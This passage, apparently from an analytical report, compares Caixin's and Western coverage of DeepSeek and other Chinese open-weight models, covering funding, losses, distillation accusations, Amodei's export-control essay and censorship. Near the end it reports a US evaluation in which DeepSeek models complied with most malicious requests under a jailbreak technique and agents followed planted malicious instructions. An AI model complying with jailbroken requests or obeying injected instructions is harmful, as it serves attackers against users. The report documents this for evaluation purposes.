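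Insiders told Caixin's Liu and colleagues that this decision was rushed and that Baidu did not yet know what to tell customers who were paying for Ernie. Baidu persisted, though, and went from no releases in 2024 on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, to more than 100 in 2025, according to Hugging Face's *One Year Since the “DeepSeek Moment”* (2026).

### Alibaba, Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax

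Alibaba had been releasing open models since 2023, but not always its best ones. In January 2025 it introduced Qwen2.5-Max, which it said surpassed DeepSeek's V3, but did not release the weights. Liu and colleagues attribute the comparison to Alibaba, but list the model among the responses to DeepSeek without mentioning that it was closed.

Alibaba released Qwen3, an open model, on 29 April. Caixin's *Alibaba Launches New AI Models* (2025), a one-paragraph briefing, again attributes to the company the claims that Qwen3 had a third of R1's parameters, performed better and cost up to 75% less to deploy because it needed fewer chips. The saving is plausible, because a model with a third of the parameters takes up about a third of the memory, which alone would cut the number of chips by two-thirds. The parameter count is weak evidence about performance, though, and Caixin cites no outside test.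 The briefing also presents Alibaba's February investment plan as if the company had announced it that day.

Moonshot had kept its early models closed, according to Interconnects' *Ranking the Chinese Open Model Builders*. On 11 July it released Kimi K2, an open mixture-of-experts model with one trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active for each token. Reuters' *Moonshot AI Joins Big Chinese Open Source Wave* (2025) describes the release as an attempt to regain a position in the domestic market. Chen, writing in the *South China Morning Post* (*Chinese unicorn Moonshot launches AI model Kimi K2 in red-hot open-source market*), stresses the company's wish for wider adoption. Later that month Zhipu released GLM-4.5, also an open model. VentureBeat reported that it matched Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet on agent benchmarks.

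Searches turn up no Caixin report on the launch of either model, but this is weak evidence because so little of its site is indexed. The summary of the year-end cover story mentions K2 as a widely discussed open model from a company that now put 80% of its effort into basic research. It also describes M2, an open model that MiniMax released in October, as popular with developers abroad. Caixin reported Zhipu's next big release, GLM-5, promptly. *Zhipu AI Launches New Model Better at Coding, Learning* (2026) relays the company's claim that GLM-5 nearly equalled Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in real programming work. As with Qwen3, the visible part of the article includes no independent result to compare with the claim.

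### Whether open weights pay

A company that publishes its weights has to earn money from something else, such as hosting the model, installing it for customers or renting out servers. Liang was not much concerned with this. According to the Reuters profile, he had told a Chinese interviewer that open source was more a cultural practice than a business one and that it gave a company soft power. He could take this view because High-Flyer had funded DeepSeek.

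Judging by its machine-generated summary, Caixin's opinion piece *Open Source Success Drives Openness in the Global AI Race* (10 February 2025) argues that neither open nor closed models are morally superior and that the two will coexist, often within one company. Alibaba already had a closed Max model and smaller open ones. The piece says that open models spread quickly and let users adapt them but struggle to make money, and that closed models had performed better but their lead was shrinking.

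The year-end cover story is gloomier. According to its summary, ByteDance and Alibaba dominated the market while the startups were losing heavily. Zhipu lost 2.36 billion yuan in the first half of 2025 on revenue of 191 million, and MiniMax lost about 3.6 billion yuan in nine months. Monthly users of Moonshot's Kimi assistant fell from 36 million in November 2024 to 9.67 million in September 2025. The January cover story also gives the 36 million figure, so that number does not rest on the summary alone.

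These numbers show that the startups were struggling, but they are poor evidence that openness was the cause. Kimi reached its peak with closed models and heavy advertising, and then had to compete with free chatbots from DeepSeek, ByteDance and Tencent. K2 came out only two months before the end of the period. ByteDance's Doubao, the most popular of the chatbots, ran on closed models, but ByteDance could also advertise it on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, and pay for its servers. According to Caixin (2026), ByteDance budgeted 160 billion yuan for AI in 2026, more than 200 times what Zhipu earned in 2025.

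MiniMax's *adjusted* loss for all of 2025 was $250 million, about half the loss that Caixin's summary gives for nine months. Adjusted figures usually leave out changes in the accounting value of investors' preferred shares, which can be very large when a company is about to list but don't use any cash. Fortune (2026) reported that MiniMax's revenue rose 159% in 2025 to $79 million, with 70% of it from overseas, and that Zhipu's rose 132% to 724 million yuan. Zhipu's revenue in the second half must therefore have been 533 million yuan, nearly three times as much as in the first. Zhipu released GLM-4.5 in July, but the model may not explain the increase, because companies that sell to Chinese institutions often book much of their revenue late in the year.

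MiniMax's foreign revenue doesn't show that M2 made money either. Caixin reported in January 2025 that the company was earning $70 million a year from advertising and subscriptions in three consumer apps. If that was accurate, the apps alone could account for nearly all its revenue in 2025. But the 159% growth that year implies revenue of only about $31 million in 2024, so Caixin's figure was probably a projection from one good month.

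Alibaba had a clearer way to profit from open-weight models than a startup without a cloud business, because it could give away Qwen and rent out the servers on which customers ran it. Its cloud revenue grew 18% in the first quarter of 2025, and sales of AI products more than doubled, according to the June summary.

The year-end summary also makes a much more positive claim about open models, that DeepSeek's models processed more tokens than any other company's in the world in the year to late 2025. This cannot be true if closed models count, because the same summary puts Doubao's usage at more than 50 trillion tokens a day, and Caixin's *Why ByteDance Matters More Than DeepSeek in the Global AI Race* (2026), a commentary by the technology writer Yu Dawei, ranks that volume behind only OpenAI and Google. The claim makes sense if the ranking covered only open models, and the summary does make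 it while discussing China's open-source community. Even then the ranking would be incomplete, because people who run downloaded weights on their own machines do not report their token use.

### R2 and the releases of 2026

In March 2025, Liu and colleagues cited unnamed sources who said that DeepSeek's next model, R2, would come out in April, months ahead of schedule. R2 did not appear that year. DeepSeek updated its existing models instead, and in January 2026 Yu wrote that none of the updates had matched the impact of R1 and that the next major release would be V4. The March article's dates for Baidu's releases were correct, but Baidu had announced those itself. The R2 forecast mattered more to the article because it supported the idea that DeepSeek was accelerating.

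The startups that had seemed most exposed to DeepSeek raised new money on the stock market. Zhipu, MiniMax and two chipmakers raised HK$17.7 billion by listing in Hong Kong in January 2026, according to the summary of an article by Caixin (2026), which misdates the listings to 2025. Zhipu's market value at times exceeded HK$1 trillion ($127.6 billion), about 1,200 times its revenue for the previous year. Its shares fell 40% in two days after Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July, Fortune (2026) reported. In March 2025, Caixin had foreseen a painful revaluation, but when it came, Zhipu's share price was much higher and the cause was another Tiger, Moonshot.

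Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, four times as many as V3. Moonshot published the full weights on 27 July, according to *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026). Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that demand for the model overwhelmed the company's servers. Open weights are useful in that situation because other companies can serve the users the developer has to turn away, though those companies also collect the fees. Investors did not seem deterred. Fortune (2026) reported that Moonshot was close to a funding round that would value it at just over $30 billion, and that both Moonshot and DeepSeek were preparing to list.

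By then openness also had official backing. In a speech in Shanghai that July, Xi laid out China's ambition to lead in setting global AI standards, and DW described "open source" as central to Beijing's case.

Alibaba kept its best models closed the longest. It had kept every Max model closed since January 2025, up to Qwen3.7-Max, while Moonshot and Zhipu took turns leading the open models. Alibaba published the weights of Qwen3.8-Max on 13 August 2026, the same day DeepSeek launched the official version of V4 Pro, according to *China’s AI Giants Embrace Open Weights, Putting Pressure on Closed-Source Rivals* (Lv, 2026). Lv expected releases like these to squeeze the prices and profits of closed competitors.

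The downloadable version of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max handles only text, while the version on Alibaba's cloud also accepts images and video and can process much longer inputs. According to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, a company that offers the model as a service and earns more than $50 million a year must negotiate a separate licence. That condition applies to the larger hosting companies, the kind of business investors considered the safest bet in early 2025.

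## Where Caixin and Western coverage differed

Caixin's cover story of 10 February 2025 ends with a section headed "DeepSeek Under Attack", about a cyberattack, foreign bans, accusations of copying and American calls for tighter chip controls. Western outlets covered the same events but more often led with the accusations. This comparison uses only a handful of Western articles, from Semafor, Fortune, CNBC and the Financial Times, and these outlets disagreed with one another, so it is better evidence about particular articles than about national habits of reporting.

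### The charge of copying

OpenAI told the Financial Times in late January 2025 that it had seen evidence of distillation, which Semafor's *OpenAI accuses DeepSeek of training competitor on its model* (2025) describes as a breach of the company's terms of service. The accusation was less firm than the headlines, since OpenAI only suspected that DeepSeek was responsible, according to a summary of the story by the Azerbaijani news agency Report, *OpenAI says it has evidence China's DeepSeek used its model* (2025). David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, sounded surer, and Nolan (2025) repeated his version in the headline *DeepSeek used OpenAI's model to train its competitor using 'distillation'*.

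Caixin erred in the other direction. Liu and colleagues attributed the accusation to some people in the "American tech community" without naming OpenAI. They reported that industry experts had dismissed it on the grounds that AI models typically learn from vast amounts of public data. They named none of these experts, and the argument is weak. Public data could explain how some of ChatGPT's text reached DeepSeek by accident, but it doesn't rule out that DeepSeek also collected answers on purpose. The machine-made summary of Liu and Qu's Chinese version says the claims "lack evidence". OpenAI had published no evidence, so "unproven" would have been accurate.

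*Nature* published the R1 paper in September 2025. DeepSeek's researchers told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, according to Scientific American. They acknowledged that the base model had probably been trained on AI-written text from the web. Huan Sun of Ohio State University found the rebuttal as convincing as it could be in a publication. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, who reviewed the paper, could not be certain, but said other labs' replication attempts suggested that DeepSeek's method was good enough without OpenAI's examples.

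OpenAI had also made o1's reasoning hard to copy. Dario Amodei noted in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that o1 showed users only its final answer. But DeepSeek's denial covers only reasoning examples from OpenAI. It leaves open whether DeepSeek used ordinary ChatGPT answers or other companies' models, and DeepSeek has still not published its training data.

The accusations became more specific in 2026. In a memo on 12 February, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek was using "new, obfuscated methods" to evade its defences, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026). Reuters, in a report carried by The News, wrote that the memo also described accounts associated with DeepSeek employees. Eleven days later, Anthropic, the American company that Amodei runs, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) of conducting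 more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Just Security, a website on law and national security, took these disclosures as proof that China's efficiency gains had not come from engineering alone. The disclosures do not prove this for V3 and R1, because the activity may have served later models.

Three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, then accused DeepSeek directly in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They state that DeepSeek had been distilling American models since at least late 2024 to train V3 and R1. They also call the $5.6 million training cost misleading because it leaves out the cost of acquiring the distilled data.

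Their list of copied models weakens the case. Eight of the twelve, including Claude 3.7, GPT-5 and Grok 4, came out after R1, so DeepSeek could have used them only for later versions. The list includes GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which were available in time, but not o1, whose abilities R1 matched.

China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless. It also said that distillation was a common, neutral technique that American companies use too, as Chen and Li (2026) reported in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, in the state-run *Global Times*. The second argument defends distillation without denying that it took place. Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) had made a similar case in May. Many Western commentators were also unsympathetic to Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reported their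 complaint that the company had faced accusations over its own data collection, though any hypocrisy on Anthropic's part has no bearing on what DeepSeek did.

DeepSeek probably did train on the output of American models at some point, so Caixin's use of the word "dismissed" now looks careless. The evidence that R1's reasoning depended on that training is much weaker.

### Amodei's essay and Wolf's reply

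Liu and colleagues wrote that Amodei had "dismissed DeepSeek's performance" while lobbying for stricter controls on chip exports. Amodei did argue for the controls in his essay, but he did not dismiss DeepSeek's performance. He credited V3 with "genuine and impressive innovations", particularly in how it stores intermediate results and uses a mixture of experts, and he thought it came close to the best American models on some important tasks. He rejected the idea that DeepSeek had changed the economics of AI.

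Amodei guessed that the cost of training a model of a given ability falls about fourfold a year. By the time DeepSeek trained V3, a model as good as GPT-4o or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet should therefore have cost a third to a quarter as much to train as those models had. He judged V3 to be worse than them, by enough to halve the expected cost again, so about one-eighth of their cost would be normal. He put the cost of Sonnet at a few tens of millions of dollars. Eight times V3's reported cost is about $45 million, so V3 cost about what the trend predicted if Sonnet cost that much, and slightly more than predicted if Sonnet cost less.

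The arithmetic is sound, but outsiders could not check all the inputs. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, objected that Amodei relied mostly on unpublished tests and compared DeepSeek's published cost with a vague figure for Anthropic. In *Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face on Dario's "On DeepSeek and Export Controls"*, Wolf said the essay left him less convinced of Anthropic's lead. Another reply, *Anthropic CEO*, pointed out that the Sonnet with the stronger coding results was newer than the version Amodei used to measure DeepSeek's lag. Still, Epoch AI's guess that DeepSeek was about six months behind in efficiency broadly matches Amodei's view.

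The Chinese version of the cover story was probably more exact than the English edition. According to the machine-generated summary of the 8 February translation, Liu and Qu reported Amodei's claim that DeepSeek's model did not surpass Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had trained months earlier. The English edition shortened this claim to the word "dismissed".

Caixin also left out Amodei's argument for export controls. He expected companies to spend any efficiency savings on training better models, so cheaper training would not reduce the demand for chips. He predicted that AI better than almost all humans at almost everything would need millions of chips and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. He thought smugglers might hide a billion dollars' worth of chips, roughly the value of the 50,000 that DeepSeek reportedly had, but were very unlikely to hide a hundred billion dollars' worth.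 He concluded that well-enforced controls would determine whether China could match the US. He did not regard DeepSeek's researchers as adversaries, but he did not want to strengthen the authoritarian government they answer to.

Caixin treated Wolf more generously. Liu and colleagues wrote that Wolf had "debunked" Amodei's claims and accused Amodei of twisting the narrative to justify protectionism. In his reply, Wolf called Amodei's essay painful to read, but he did not accuse Amodei of protectionism, and he described himself as a great admirer of Anthropic. He mainly argued that talk of an arms race makes little sense when anyone can download one side's model. He also argued that open models make users less vulnerable to a failure at a single company's data centre.

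Wolf correctly noted that the essay ignores DeepSeek's publication of its weights, which let American companies use V3 as freely as Chinese ones. But no one gets chips from published weights, so Wolf largely did not answer Amodei's main argument for the controls.

Western accounts of the essay differed from one another. A CNBC report carried by NBC DFW led with Amodei's remark that DeepSeek's people were not adversaries. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is 'Existentially Important'* was at least as hostile as Caixin, and summed up his position as a preference for all-powerful American-owned AI over all-powerful Chinese-owned AI.

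### The cyberattack, the bans and censorship

Liu and colleagues report that attackers flooded DeepSeek's servers with traffic on 26 January, shutting down its website and its service for developers for several days. The Chinese security company 360 called the attack a highly organised campaign, possibly aimed at disrupting China's progress in AI. Caixin gives no other source for this motive. Ordinary demand was also overloading DeepSeek in those weeks, so the attack may not explain every failure.

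The article then lists bans on DeepSeek's applications by the US Navy, NASA and the Texas state government, but doesn't give their reasons. A common worry was that the app sends users' data to China. Wolf noted that companies can avoid this by downloading the model and running it themselves. Caixin had a stronger case with Senator Josh Hawley, who wanted to restrict even open-source models. It reported that people online had mocked him for contradicting the principles of a free internet.

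The English editions of the two early cover stories do not mention that DeepSeek's chatbot refused to answer some political questions. Western reporters tried such questions at once, and the Guardian reported on 28 January that the chatbot would not discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown. The English editions do not cover safety tests either. Part of an interview with Amodei by ChinaTalk, an American newsletter and podcast, was about DeepSeek producing information about biological weapons when asked.

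The longer Chinese text of the February cover story might discuss these subjects. The machine-made summaries of its two translations do not mention them, but those summaries leave out a lot. Liu and Cheng's January analysis does not mention either subject.

Caixin, which is based in Beijing, could hardly have listed the questions that the chatbot refused, because the magazine is subject to the same censorship. Censorship does not explain why its coverage left out the safety tests, since weapons risks are not a forbidden subject in China. Caixin's editors may have thought that costs and share prices mattered more to their business readers.

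In September 2025, the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published its own evaluation of DeepSeek's models. It found that the most secure one complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for bypassing safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. Agents built on that model were 12 times as likely as American ones to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as American ones. Critics saw the report as political, and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, used it to warn against relying on foreign AI. Those political concerns are a reason to want independent tests, but the gap between 94% and 8% is too wide to be explained by presentation.

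### Rivalry and the state press

Commentators widely called R1's release a "Sputnik moment", as Just Security recalled a year later, after the 1957 Soviet satellite that shocked the US into spending heavily on science. Some coverage was more suspicious. *DeepSeek isn't China's only new AI model* (Lim, 2025), published in Fortune, reported that analysts were calling a flurry of Chinese releases "coordinated psyops".

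Other Western articles treated the release as a matter of trade and industry. The Financial Times' *DeepSeek changes rules of AI's great game* compared it to the "China shock", the flood of cheap Chinese goods that benefited consumers in rich countries but eliminated factory jobs, and suggested that DeepSeek might be bad for American technology giants but a windfall for everyone else. In March, Fortune (2025) argued that AI could follow solar panels and electric vehicles as an industry in which China profited from being a "fast follower", a term Liu and Cheng had used in January.

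Caixin also used the language of rivalry. In its February cover story, it called DeepSeek possibly the biggest challenge yet to "America's AI supremacy", and in its review of 2025 Caixin (2026) described AI as the most consequential field of competition between the US and China. Its early reporting differed from Western coverage in its detail about Chinese business. Yuan Jinhui of SiliconFlow told Caixin that Liang Wenfeng had advised him to prepare servers before V3 came out. Yuan hesitated because of the rent, then had to work around the clock when R1 took off, and called the delay "a major miscalculation". The same article lists the cloud companies and chipmakers that adopted the models and the dates they did so. Nvidia added V3 to one of its products soon after the crash.

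Caixin also published more patriotic writing. In *What Insights Does DeepSeek Offer for China's Economy?* (2025), the investment strategist Chen Changhua wrote that DeepSeek had given China's national confidence a remarkable boost. He saw it as a David and Goliath story because the company had received little state money and most of its core team had studied at Chinese universities. Caixin's shorter English version, *How Will DeepSeek Change China?* (2025), kept the claim about confidence. But according to machine-generated summaries of both versions, Chen expected little immediate benefit to the economy, which still depended on property and consumption.

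An article from the same month by Xinhua, the state news agency, helps separate Caixin's own approach from what Chinese media had in common. Xinhua (2025) attributed DeepSeek's success to openness and quoted R1's own answer on the point. It tied the model to China's official initiative on governing AI, listed training workshops for developing countries, and criticised unnamed people for treating the technology as a contest. It did not mention the cyberattack, the bans or the accusation of copying. Like Caixin, it also did not mention censored answers.

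Xinhua and Caixin both quote the economist Daron Acemoglu. Xinhua cites his criticism of zero-sum thinking to support international cooperation, while Caixin cites his low forecast for productivity growth as a reason to doubt that investment in AI will pay off.

The February cover story ends rather like Xinhua's article, with Yuan saying that open source puts the world on your side and that geopolitical games are a losing strategy. But the Xinhua article has nothing comparable to the cover story's pages on spending, server rents and business mistakes. Caixin also later published a less flattering view of DeepSeek. According to the machine-generated summary of a commentary by Yu (2026), Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, thought DeepSeek's cost advantage was exaggerated and that its advances amounted to catching up. Amodei had argued much the same a year earlier.
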